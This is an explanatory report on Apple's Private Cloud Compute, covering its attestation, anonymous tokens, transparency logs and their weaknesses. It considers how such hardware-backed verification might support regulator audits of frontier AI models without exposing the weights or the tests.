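# Apple's Private Cloud Compute and What It Offers Regulator Audits of Frontier AI Models

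## What Private Cloud Compute is, and why auditors might learn from it

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system that Apple uses for artificial intelligence requests too large for a phone, tablet or laptop to handle. Apple introduced it in 2024 along with Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in its operating systems. On a Mac, for example, a small local model proofreads a paragraph, but a request to summarize the same paragraph goes to a PCC server. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) traced which features run on the device and which use PCC. They found that the system chooses in the background, without notifying the user or offering a setting that keeps everything on the device. According to the system description that Apple (2026) gave its auditor, PCC is available on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, the Vision Pro headset and,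 with a suitable iPhone nearby, many Apple Watches.

Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even Apple's own administrators, can see the user's data on these servers, and that outsiders can check this without taking Apple's word for it. The second promise matters for AI regulation. When a public authority wants to test an advanced model, the company will not hand over the model, and the authority would rather not show the company its tests. Each side therefore needs evidence of what a computer did with material that side may not inspect. PCC produces roughly this kind of evidence for a great many people.

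### A model has to read the request

Messaging services such as Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device holds the key, so the company in between cannot read it. This works because the company only has to deliver the message. A large language model has to compute on the words themselves, so the recipient is now a server that the operator controls, and that server needs unencrypted access. Apple's engineers explain in *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that announced the system, that this need rules out end-to-end encryption in the usual sense.

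Most cloud AI services handle this with promises, and Apple's engineers list several ways a sincere promise can fail. A new version of the service may log more than the old one. A load balancer, which spreads traffic over many servers, may write thousands of requests to disk during debugging. Administrators who log in with broad access during an outage may copy user data by accident, and criminals try to steal those logins. Courts can also order companies to hand over data. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, which forced OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

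Dittmar and colleagues point out that a PCC server can still read the request, and that no cryptographic protocol can make a machine delete what it has read. Software has to do the deleting, so the privacy of the whole system depends on which software the server is running. Apple's harder task was to let someone far away check which software that was.

### How a distant machine can prove what it is running

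The tools for this are older than PCC, and they build on one another.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder of a private key can also sign a statement, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Encryption alone lets a phone send a server a message that no eavesdropper can read, but whoever controls an ordinary server also controls its private key.

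An enclave, formally called a "trusted execution environment", is a part of a computer whose hardware keeps its contents hidden from the machine's operator. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) likens it to a small shielded computer inside a computer. A program in the enclave can create a private key there that stays out of the operator's reach, because an operator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. Apple puts its protective boundary around a whole server, which it calls a PCC node.

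Hidden contents could still include a program that copies every request and sends it elsewhere. The phone therefore also needs a way to identify the software exactly, and a hash provides one. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct two files that share one. A measurement is a hash used as a cryptographic fingerprint of an exact piece of software or data. The hardware usually takes it as the program loads. A measurement doesn't show whether the program is any good. To find that out, somebody has to get hold of the program and study it.

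Attestation brings these pieces together. It is a statement, signed with a key held in hardware, of which measured software a machine is running. In the scheme that Schnabl and colleagues describe, an attestation has three parts: the measurements, some extra data of the program's choosing, and a signature over both. The extra data matters more than it may seem to, because the program can put its own public key there. A distant party can then proceed as follows:

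1. Check the signature.
2. Compare the measurements with those of software that it already trusts.
3. Encrypt its secret to the public key in the attestation, which only that software on that machine can unlock.

All of this depends on keeping the signing key secure. An attestation relies on a hardware component and a manufacturer key, together called the root of trust, and anyone who extracted such a key could sign false statements about any software. Schnabl and colleagues concede that users of their design must trust the hardware vendor, in their case Amazon. When Apple launched PCC, the root of trust was Apple's own server hardware. A user who doubts Apple's privacy claims therefore still has to rely on Apple's chips and on Apple's account of how it made them.

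### The five requirements

Apple's engineers set themselves five requirements in the 2024 announcement. In plain words:

1. Stateless computation. A node may use personal data only to answer the request, and must keep nothing once it has sent the answer, whether in logs or in copies for debugging. Apple staff must not be able to see the data even while the node is working on it.
2. Enforceable guarantees. Technical means, and not company policy, must impose the protections. PCC therefore cannot depend for its privacy on outside components such as load balancers, whose behavior is hard to pin down.
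3. No privileged runtime access. Engineers get no special way in, even during a serious outage, and no way to create one by loading extra software onto a running node.
4. Non-targetability. An attacker who wants one particular person's data must have to attack the whole system, which is far more likely to attract notice. Apple includes attackers who tamper with servers before they reach the data center.
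5. Verifiable transparency. Researchers must be able to inspect the software and to confirm that the same software is running in production.

The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), called non-targetability an interesting idea that nobody had yet applied to machine learning. It may not stop a determined attacker from breaking into some node, but it is meant to make the break-in nearly useless for spying on a chosen person. Apple contrasts this with a common cloud design in which every application server holds the credentials for the entire database, so one compromised server exposes everyone.

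Without verifiable transparency, outsiders could not tell whether a company met the other four requirements. Apple therefore publishes the measurements of all PCC software in a transparency log, a public list that Apple can add to but cannot remove entries from without detection. A user's device sends requests only to nodes that attest to running software on the list. Apple also committed to publishing the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can study it.

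### From the announcement to Google's data centers

Apple announced PCC in June 2024. In the following weeks it gave auditors and a few selected researchers early access to its inspection tools. It opened those tools to everyone that October, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment* (2024). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the release, which included a long technical guide, source code for some important components, and the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), which runs the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple also offered rewards of up to $1 million for finding flaws, with the largest for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any permissions.

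The accounting firm Ernst & Young examines PCC under SOC 3, a standard format that the American accountants' institute created for reports on a company's internal controls. Apple now issues a SOC 3 report every quarter, each covering the previous twelve months. The earliest on its list, Apple's SOC 3 report for 2025, covers the year to July 31, 2025, though the posted copy is dated February 4, 2026. Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls were effective, but it examined only the provisioning system, the process by which Apple checks new servers and issues them certificates. The firm expressly gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, so the report is not an audit of a model.

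In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, on servers with NVIDIA and Intel chips. Until then PCC had used only Apple's chips and operated within Apple's infrastructure, as Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* notes, though some of those machines were in colocation companies' buildings. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* repeats the five requirements unchanged, and Apple still controls the software on all PCC servers.

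Google and Meta also have similar systems in production, according to the LessWrong essay. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature called Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that the feature uses protected hardware and verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs, and that it is at the alpha stage, with no price yet. The comparison with audits is less hypothetical than it was in 2024, because a developer of frontier models (the most capable models of the day) is now testing such a system on its own service.

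### The audit problem

Training an AI model produces weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A small model such as Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, and frontier models have far more. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer that has spent heavily on training will not want to send them to a government office. The government may not want to be responsible for guarding them either.

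The regulator also needs to keep its test questions secret. If the developer sees them beforehand, it can train the model on them, and a good score then means very little. Sending the questions to the developer's ordinary online service leaves the weights with the developer, but the developer can read every question as it arrives. The regulator also has only the developer's assurance that the model answering is the one the public will get. Schnabl and colleagues note that existing audits rely on contracts and manual procedures to cover these gaps.

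They propose instead that both sides encrypt their secrets to the same enclave. The tests run inside, a single overall result comes out, and an attestation ties that result to the hash of the model and the hash of the tests. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper on governing AI through its chips, draws *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025)

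 readers' attention to the same two-way secrecy: the regulator gets no direct view of the model, and whoever operates the hardware gets no direct view of the tests.

Commercial services already attempt something close to this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, supporting software and standing instructions. Official audits require more than this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that a developer could in principle prove facts about a model to a regulator without revealing the weights, but that the method still needs research and development before governments could depend on it for AI chips.

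The two cases compare as follows.

| | PCC | Audit of a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the secret? | The user, whose request must stay hidden from Apple | The developer holds the weights and the regulator holds the tests; each must stay hidden from the other |
| Who runs the machine? | Apple, and since June 2026 also Google | Undecided: the developer, a cloud company or a public body |
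| Who writes the software? | Apple | The auditor writes the tests and the developer the code that runs the model; both must accept the software that surrounds them |
| Who checks? | The user's device at each request, and outside researchers who study the published software | Both parties before they hand anything over, and later anyone who relies on the result |

When Apple launched PCC, it owned the weights, ran the machines and wrote the software. The only data that had to be hidden from Apple was the user's. An audit splits these roles among parties with opposed interests. PCC's move to Google Cloud begins to split them too, since one company writes the software and another runs the machines.

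The software is probably the most awkward part of PCC to adapt for audits. Apple's devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved, and a user who dislikes this can turn Apple Intelligence off. Under the same arrangement, a regulator would be examining a developer with software that the developer wrote and could replace, so the two sides would need to agree on a program, study it and fix its measurement in advance. Schnabl and colleagues want to publish the enclave's software and build scripts so that anyone can rebuild the test environment, and they compare this to PCC. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because Dittmar and colleagues found that outsiders cannot rebuild PCC's software from source. Apple has released only part of the code and does not offer reproducible builds, which would let anyone turn published source code into exactly the program that Apple ships.

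## How a PCC node protects a request

Most of what outsiders know about how PCC works internally comes from Apple's own design documents. These describe what Apple promises and how it intends to keep each promise, but they don't prove that the mechanisms work or that Apple built all of them as described. Apple announced the design in 2024 and followed with a Security Guide that it still revises. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policy pages, captured the table of contents from a recent revision. According to that table, PCC now also generates images, synthesizes speech and describes home security video. A few entries don't fit easily with what Apple wrote in 2024.

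Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarize a long email, and the task needs a server. The phone has to show that it is allowed to use PCC, find suitable nodes, and encrypt the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it. A node then has to return the summary and delete the request data.

### Permission without a name

Apple doesn't charge for PCC, so it needs to restrict access to eligible devices and limit heavy use. It does this with anonymous tokens, because an ordinary login would put the user's name on every request. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, and Dittmar and colleagues each traced these tokens.

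The phone first proves to Apple's Identity Service that it is a genuine Apple device with a suitable operating system. In return, it gets a "token-granting token", a credential that lasted at least several days in tests by Zhou and colleagues. It presents this credential to a different server, the Token Granting Service, which issues single-use tokens in batches until the user reaches a daily limit. The phone aims to keep 50 of these tokens in stock and uses one for each request.

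Jonathan Mortensen, who is building a similar service for companies other than Apple, compared this to an arcade in a talk written up as AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (2025). Visitors buy coins at the counter and spend them at the machines, which take any valid coin without a record of who bought it.

Each token is a different number, so if Apple saw the number when it signed the token, it could recognize the token when it came back. To keep tokens anonymous, Apple uses blind signatures. The phone disguises the number, Apple signs the disguised version, and the phone removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number.

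In the RSA signature scheme, the signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All arithmetic is modulo n, meaning that only the remainder after division by n is kept. The signature on a number m is mᵈ, and anyone can check it by raising it to the power e, which gives back m. For a blind signature, the phone picks a random number r and sends the signer m × rᵉ. The signer raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r because d undoes e. The phone then divides by r to get the signature, mᵈ.

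Real keys have hundreds of digits, but a toy example can use n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, with a token of 5 and r = 2. The phone computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. Apple's server returns 28, the remainder when 7⁷ is divided by 33. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14. This is a valid signature because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original token. Apple has seen only 7 and 28. A different r would have turned another token into the same 7, so Apple cannot work out which token it signed.

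An anonymous credential alone could prove eligibility, but the phone uses the same one for days. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Apple added the single-use tokens because a reused credential works as an identifier even without a name on it. The long-lived credential still travels inside the encrypted request, which Dittmar and colleagues explain would let Apple act against abuse in the future. A node that kept these credentials could tell which requests came from the same device, so the design relies on the node not keeping them. The live system also departs from the protocol in places, and Zhou and colleagues used tokens stolen from one Mac on another. This attack targeted the victim's allowance, not the text of their requests.

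### A relay between the user and Apple

An anonymous token does little to hide the user if the request comes directly from their home internet address. PCC therefore uses a form of Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that routes requests through a relay run by another company, in this case Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay receives the user's address and encrypted data it cannot open, then forwards the data to Apple's servers from its own address. Only the Identity Service communicates with the phone directly, since it has to check the device anyway.

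The information ends up divided like this:

| Party | What it handles | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity Service (Apple) | The device and user asking for access | The number on the token it signs, and all requests |
| Relay (Cloudflare or Fastly) | The user's internet address | The tokens and the text of the request |
| Token Granting Service (Apple) | A valid long-lived credential | The user's name and address |
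| Gateway and load balancers (Apple) | A single-use token and limited routing information, such as which model the request needs | The user's address and the text of the request |
| PCC node (Apple) | The text of the request and the long-lived credential | The user's name and address, unless the text contains them |

The exception for the node is large. Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple can strip identifying details from the data around a request, but has virtually no way to filter them out of the request itself. For example, a request that contains an email will usually include the sender's name.

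The separation also holds only while Apple and the relay companies keep their records apart. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains that if Fastly and Cloudflare colluded with Apple, they could identify a user's request and route that user to a compromised node. Apple's second requirement calls for technical means instead of company policy, but here PCC depends on separate companies choosing not to pool their records, and no attestation could prove that they don't.

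### Checking the nodes before sending anything

The phone requests nodes from a load balancer, which returns a list of those most likely to be free. A background program on the phone, privatecloudcomputed, then validates each node's attestation, checking for a certificate from Apple and for software that appears in the public log.

The phone now encrypts the request, which consists of the prompt, the choice of model and some settings for running it, with a payload key. It then encrypts that key separately to the public key of each approved node, so any of those nodes can decrypt the request but no other machine can. A gateway removes an outer layer of encryption, checks the single-use token and forwards the rest, which it has no key to decrypt. Users therefore don't have to trust Apple's gateways and load balancers with their text. In the AI Engineer talk, Mortensen counted roughly six layers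 of encryption on the way to the node.

When a request needs more than one node, a proxy node receives it and passes work to the others, which the phone does not check itself. The guide's contents list, as ConductAtlas captured it, calls this "transitive trust", meaning that nodes validate one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device. The phone therefore relies on the proxy node's software to check the others correctly.

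### What the node can run

According to Zhou and colleagues, a PCC node is essentially a Mac that runs a customized and much reduced version of iOS. Apple fixes the node's software in advance because an attestation would be worth little if someone could add a program after the phone had checked it.

When a node starts up, Secure Boot makes each stage of the software check the signature on the next stage before running it, beginning with code built into the chip. After that, the node runs only code on a list that Apple calls a trust cache. Apple signs this list and approves it for the particular node. The Secure Enclave loads the list so that nothing can change it while the node is running. The model's files have similar protection.

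The Secure Enclave is a separate processor in Apple's chips that guards keys. In a PCC node, it protects the private key that decrypts requests, while the language model runs outside it. Apple guarantees that nobody can duplicate or extract this key. An attacker with a copy could pass off an ordinary computer as the node.

The fixed list also rules out just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new machine code as it runs. Machine learning software widely uses this technique to speed up Python, but it has repeatedly led to security holes. Trail of Bits, which reviewed the design in June 2024 from Apple's announcement alone, approved of excluding it. The firm had published attacks that alter machine learning software while it runs, including one that swaps a model's weights as the model loads, and it expected signed, precompiled code to stop such attacks.

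Bugs in the permitted code remain a danger. To reduce the risk, Apple wrote the parts that control and dispatch requests in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors, and runs the program that first processes each request in a separate region of memory. An attacker who compromises that program with a malformed request should be able to reach little else.

A node's behavior depends on its configuration as well as its code. The contents list from ConductAtlas mentions properties that Apple can configure while nodes are running, and files that it distributes to them between restarts. Zhou and colleagues found one such setting in the published source code, which controls whether a node rejects a request with an invalid long-lived credential. By default, the node does not reject the request. An outsider who knows which program a node is running may therefore also need to know how Apple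 has configured it.

### Forgetting the request

A node relies only on software to delete user data, so Apple adds safeguards in case deletion fails. The program that runs the model deletes a request's data after finishing the request. Some data might stay in memory by mistake, so the node periodically recycles the memory regions that handle user data. Other data might reach the disk, so the Secure Enclave encrypts the data volume with random keys that it generates at every reboot and never saves. After a restart, the old keys no longer exist, so nobody can read what was on the volume.

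The disk protection takes effect only when the node restarts. If a bug wrote a request to disk on Monday and the node didn't restart until Friday, any software on the node with permission to read the request could read it all week.

Language models also leave intermediate results on the server. While a model writes its answer, the server keeps these results for all the text so far in a store called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes an open alternative to PCC, cites research showing that the contents of such a cache are enough to reconstruct the user's prompt, so deleting the text alone doesn't protect it. The paper's standard requires a server to wipe the cache before the answer leaves, and it gives PCC full marks for not retaining data. That rating is based on public documents, so it applies to Apple's design,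 not to the behavior of a live node.

Newer uses of PCC fit the word "stateless" less well. Apple promised in 2024 to keep no user data after returning a response. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured includes a Multi-Turn Agent, which handles conversations and the use of software tools over a persistent connection "with bounded cross-request state". When a second question builds on the first, either the phone has to send everything again or the node has to keep some data between requests, and Apple seems to have allowed the node to do so within limits. If the node deletes this data when the connection closes, Apple's promise now applies to a whole conversation instead of a single request. That is still far from storing chat histories, but an intruder on the node would find more data than if it were deleted after each response.

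### No way in for administrators

Engineers can manage ordinary servers by typing commands into a remote shell, but PCC nodes don't have one. Mortensen explained in the AI Engineer talk that removing the login program eliminates this way in, which a rule against logging in would not do. Apple also left out debugging tools, and nobody can switch a node into Developer Mode. A staff member who found another way in could not load new tools, because the trust cache would not list them.

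Apple's engineers still need to know whether a node is working. A general-purpose logging system would let any part of the software write out any text, including a user's prompt, so Apple built the nodes without one. Only logs and measurements in a format Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand can leave the node. Such a format might allow an error code and a duration, for example, with no field that could hold a sentence from an email.

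In 2024 Trail of Bits objected that nobody outside Apple could judge this arrangement without seeing which fields the logs contained. That October Apple published the source code of splunkloggingd, the program that filters logs before they leave a node, so researchers can at least study the filter. Trail of Bits also thought that so little logging might harm the service. If users' requests gradually drift away from the model's training data, the answers get worse, and Apple's staff may not have the information to notice. Mortensen noted a similar difficulty with billing, since a company cannot easily charge a named customer for requests that it cannot link to anyone.

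ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* reproduces excerpts from the August 2026 text of the guide, which still include Apple's ban on privileged access. However, the contents list also includes "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities". The two are compatible if the debugging tools cannot reach user data, but researchers would have to confirm this in the software.

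### Checks on the hardware

These protections assume that the chips are genuine and that nobody has added anything to the circuit boards. Apple plans for an attacker with physical access to a node who can defeat some of its hardware security and perhaps extract data as the node processes it.

At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, which ought to reveal an added or substituted chip. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Apple examines the server again when it reaches the data center. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. The node receives a certificate for its keys, which derive from an identifier unique to its Secure Enclave, only after these checks. Phones do not send data to a node without a valid certificate, so a spy who swapped a server in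 transit would have to get the replacement past the checks before it could receive any requests.

The documented procedure looks thorough, but everyone who carries it out, apart from the observer, answers to Apple. Researchers can download PCC's software but have no comparable way to inspect its boards. In a hypothetical example from Mortensen, every chip leaves the factory with the same trivial private key, so the attestations look correct but prove nothing. Apple's design documents cannot establish whether staff carry out the checks, but Apple (2026) publishes its auditor's reports on this.

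### Target diffusion, with numbers

Apple uses "target diffusion" to protect users if a small attack succeeds. The load balancer that picks the nodes has no name or address for the user, so it cannot steer a particular person's requests to a particular machine. The phone also encrypts each request so that only a small part of the fleet can decrypt it.

Suppose the fleet has N nodes and each phone encrypts its request to k of them, chosen without regard to the user. Any given node can then decrypt about k/N of all requests. With invented figures of 10,000 nodes and 50 chosen per request, an attacker who had taken over one node could decrypt one request in 200, and could not choose whose. The attacker would probably get fewer. If only one of the 50 nodes receives the request, an attacker who cannot also copy the traffic to the other 49 gets roughly one request in 10,000.

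The share rises as the attacker takes over more of the fleet. If the attacker controls c nodes, a request is safe only when none of them is on its list, and the probability of that is about (1 − c/N)ᵏ. With the same invented figures:

| Nodes under the attacker's control | Share of requests the attacker could open |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 40% |
| 500 | about 92% |

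An attacker who controlled 1% of the nodes could thus expose up to 40% of requests. With lists of 5, the same 100 nodes would expose only about 5%. But a short list is more likely to consist entirely of busy nodes, so Apple presumably has to trade privacy against speed.

Diffusion also protects a single request better than it protects a person who sends many. If the attacker has a 0.5% chance of being able to open each request, the chance that it could open at least one of a person's 200 requests is about 63%. The attacker cannot make this happen and may not recognize the person when it does. This makes PCC a poor place to spy on a particular journalist or minister, but it is much less of an obstacle to a thief who would accept anybody's data.

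An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put the compromised node on everyone's list. Apple says outsiders can detect this by auditing the selection statistically. In the example, a node should appear on about 5 of every 1,000 lists, so one that appeared on all 1,000 would stand out. Trail of Bits argued in 2024 that an attacker with that much control should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditors collect them at the network level. The load balancer also favors nodes that are ready, so lists will be uneven even without an attack, and a patient attacker could hide a modest bias in them.

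The best place to collect the data may be the phone, since a load balancer cannot alter a list it has already sent. The guide's table of contents includes a report of transparency data on users' devices. For an audit, someone would have to gather these records from a large number of users, who chose PCC partly to avoid having their activity collected.

### What is left of the 2024 criticism

Trail of Bits called PCC's conventional security excellent. Its doubts were mostly about machine learning, and it raised them before Apple had released any code.

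One doubt was whether Apple would ever train models on PCC. A model retains traces of its training data in its weights, so training on users' requests would break the promise to keep nothing. Apple's announcement said that PCC would use the data only to answer requests. Dittmar and colleagues consider this a significant difference from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers, they write, store chat histories and use them to improve their models.

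The firm also worried about graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do much of a model's arithmetic. Earlier in 2024 it had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program on a shared GPU read the output of another program's language model. Apple's M2 chips still had the flaw that June, though NVIDIA's chips were never affected. Swift does not protect against such leaks, because Apple probably writes its GPU code in its own Metal framework, which does not enforce memory safety. Target diffusion should help, since an attacker cannot choose to share a node with a particular victim. Researchers can now run demonstration models in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, but it uses the GPU of the Mac it runs on, so it is poorly suited to finding leaks in PCC's server hardware.

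The most lasting objection is that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple designs the chips, certifies them and runs the service. If an insider with enough access certified a key that was not in any Secure Enclave, its holder could claim to be running any approved software, and phones would encrypt requests to it. *OpenPcc* makes the same criticism two years later and argues that the party that runs a service must not also vouch for it. Nothing Apple has published removes the problem. The source code for CloudAttestation, which builds and validates attestations, lets researchers see how a phone examines the evidence, but the phone would perform the same steps whether the certified key was in a sealed server or on the insider's laptop. On Google's servers, Apple now relies on at least two independent vendors to vouch for the components that could leak user data, but the nodes built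 on Apple's own chips still depend on Apple alone.

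## How outsiders can check which software is running

The measurement in an attestation isn't enough for a phone to distinguish an ordinary release from one that someone at Apple built to copy users' requests. The phone therefore checks whether the measurement appears in the transparency log, a public list of releases. Apple promises that no release can be removed from the log without being noticed.

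An ordinary web page couldn't support that promise, because Apple could edit the page without the next visitor noticing. Keeping full copies of the list and comparing them would reveal any edits, but it would be demanding for a phone. Log operators usually solve this with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, which reduces the whole list to one short fingerprint.

### How the hash tree works

An appendix of Apple's Security Guide covers the company's own log protocol, according to the contents list that ConductAtlas captured. The general method is simple enough to work through by hand.

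Suppose the log holds eight releases with measurements m1 to m8. Write H(a, b) for the hash of a followed by b. The operator builds the tree from the bottom:

1. Hash each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. Hash neighbors together in pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78.
3. Pair the results again: h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78).
4. Hash the last two together: root = H(h1234, h5678).

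The operator signs the root and the number of entries. Changing one character of an entry changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root.

Suppose a node attests to release 3. The phone has m3 from the attestation and the signed root from the log, and it needs proof that release 3 is in the log. This proof, called an inclusion proof, consists of the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The phone hashes m3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the signed root, release 3 is in the log. To fake a proof for an unlisted release, an attacker would have to find different inputs that hash to the same root, which is not feasible.

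The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each new level doubles the number of releases that fit. Three hashes are enough for eight (2³) releases, and twenty are enough for 1,048,576 (2²⁰). If each hash is 32 bytes long, the phone downloads 640 bytes for the larger tree instead of a list of about 34 megabytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a researcher saved the root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six releases. The log now has eight, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The researcher combines h1234 with h56, which should give the old root. Combining h56 with h78 gives h5678, and combining h1234 with h5678 should give the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are unchanged. If Apple had replaced release 2 in the meantime, no value of h1234 could have produced both roots.

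### The rule on the phone

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the phone's decision as a formula:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

Here B is the software on the node, m(B) is its measurement, L is the log, and ∧ means "and". The phone accepts the node only if the attestation verifies and the measurement is in the log. It rejects a genuine node running unlisted software because that software's measurement is not in the log. It also rejects a laptop that copies a listed measurement, because the laptop has no certified key to sign the attestation with.

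Apple approves the boot files separately for each node, so the raw files differ even when the software is the same, which complicates comparing nodes with a list. The guide has an appendix on constructing a release from a node's boot ticket, presumably by leaving out whatever is specific to that machine.

Unlike most online services, PCC would stop working if Apple stopped publishing its software, because phones send data only to nodes whose software has been publicly logged. Even an emergency fix written during an outage would have to be logged before phones would send anything to the nodes running it. The web uses the same idea for certificates, the signed statements that link a site to its public key. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes the intent that browsers will eventually reject any certificate missing from a public log, which in effect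 forces issuers to log all of them.

Apple slightly overstates the protection when it calls the publication of its software images an enforceable guarantee. The phone enforces only the rule that a software measurement must be listed in the log. If Apple logged a release but never uploaded the software itself, a phone following this rule would keep sending requests. Researchers would notice the missing file, but the pressure on Apple would then come from them and the press, not from the phone.

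Apple also writes the software on the phone, so a later update could weaken the check. Outsiders can look for such a change by examining the client programs. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered those in macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2 and identified the one that validates attestations, but someone would have to repeat this work for later versions.

### Who keeps the log

Apple runs the log itself. The two kinds of proof catch an operator who rewrites the log for everyone, but an operator could also keep two versions of it. *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on private database lookups, explains this "split-view attack" with website certificates. The operator gives browsers a version that contains a malicious certificate, so they accept the certificate. It gives the people who monitor the log a version without that certificate, so they find nothing to report.

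In the example with eight releases, phones would receive a log whose eighth release copies requests, while researchers would receive a log whose eighth release is harmless. All the inclusion and consistency proofs would be valid within each version of the log.

Outsiders can catch this by comparing the root a phone holds with the root a researcher holds. Both logs have eight entries, so the roots should match. If they differ and Apple signed both, that is proof of cheating. IETF's *Key Transparency* (2023), a draft internet standard for logs of users' encryption keys, calls the two versions a "forked view" and describes it as permanent. No consistency proof can lead from one version to the other, so the operator has to keep everyone on the version they first saw forever. If it ever showed someone the other version, anyone who checks consistency could detect the fork.

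Someone still has to compare the roots. *Gyokuro* mentions independent monitors, many of which keep full copies of certificate logs; client devices that exchange what they have seen; and blockchains. Another option is to have outside witnesses check that each new root is consistent with the last and add their own signatures to it. Phones could then ignore any root without enough signatures, and an operator who wanted to show different users different versions of the log would need witnesses willing to sign both.

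When Apple opened its research tools in October 2024, kfreds, a Hacker News user who had spent four years working on a transparency log called Sigsum, asked Apple to add witness cosignatures. Apple has not named a witness in its announcements, or an independent organization that keeps a full copy of the log. Fixing this would probably take little work. Anyone can already use Apple's tools to check the log's consistency, and users can view some transparency data on their own devices. Much of the material for comparing views of the log therefore exists, but no organization seems to have the job of comparing them.

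Other services use logs hosted by an outside party. In its account of Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, sysdesign-wiki lists outside hosting as a requirement, so that a compromised operator cannot also rewrite the log. Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* describes a smaller commercial service that records its measurements in the log of Sigstore, a public project for signing software. An outside host could still show different versions of the log to different people, but a dishonest service would need the host's help to do this.

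### What Apple publishes

The log contains only measurements, and studying the software requires the software. Apple has committed to publishing the following:

- The measurements of all code that runs on PCC nodes, in the log.
- The binaries of every production release, meaning the operating system, the applications and all other relevant programs in the form in which the machines run them. Apple publishes these within 90 days of logging a release, or earlier if the relevant software updates come out sooner.
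- Boot firmware in readable form. This covers iBoot, which starts the operating system, and sepOS, which runs on the Secure Enclave. Apple had not released either one unencrypted for any earlier platform.
- Source code for some of the components that matter most to security.

A researcher who downloads a binary can hash it and check the result against the log. The firmware is "readable" only in the sense that specialists no longer have to break its encryption. They still have to translate the machine code back into something a person can follow.

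Besides CloudAttestation and the log filter, the source code includes the tools behind the Virtual Research Environment (VRE) and Thimble, a project containing the phone's side of the exchange. Ecosyste.ms' *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)*, a catalog entry from April 2025, lists the whole repository at 1.49 megabytes, far smaller than an operating system.

The code is not open source either. The developer Saagar Jha pointed out that Apple grants only a limited 90-day license to use it, which is separate from the 90-day limit for binaries. Jha also found it odd that Apple posted code on those terms on GitHub, where users can normally view and copy public projects. The license may be enough for a researcher looking for one flaw, but it's a poor fit for anyone who wants to maintain a public analysis over several years.

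Apple has promised to publish all binaries for the nodes in Google's data centers as well.

### What can happen in 90 days

A phone can accept a release as soon as it is in the log, but Apple may not publish the binary until up to 90 days later. Until then, people may be sending requests to software that nobody outside Apple has been able to inspect. Husain and Nguyen note that the delay applies only to some releases, in circumstances that Apple specifies in its guide.

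In *PCC VRE*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reported that Apple's tool had verified the log but could not download release 41303. An Apple engineer replied that the tool shows the ten latest releases by default, and that Apple had not yet published the files for any of them. The engineer suggested listing 50 releases and looking for those marked as downloadable. The user could confirm that all ten releases were properly logged, but could not examine any of them.

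Suppose Apple, or someone able to coerce it, logged a release on March 1 that copied requests, ran it for a week and then replaced it. The binary would be due for publication by May 30. Apple couldn't publish a cleaned-up version, since its hash would differ from the one in the log. It would have to publish the real binary and hope nobody found the extra code, or publish nothing and leave an obvious gap. kfreds argued on Hacker News that the main strength of such systems against insiders is that they force an attacker to conspire with others and make explicit claims that can later be proved false. The risk of exposure should deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it wouldn't protect people whose requests had already been copied.

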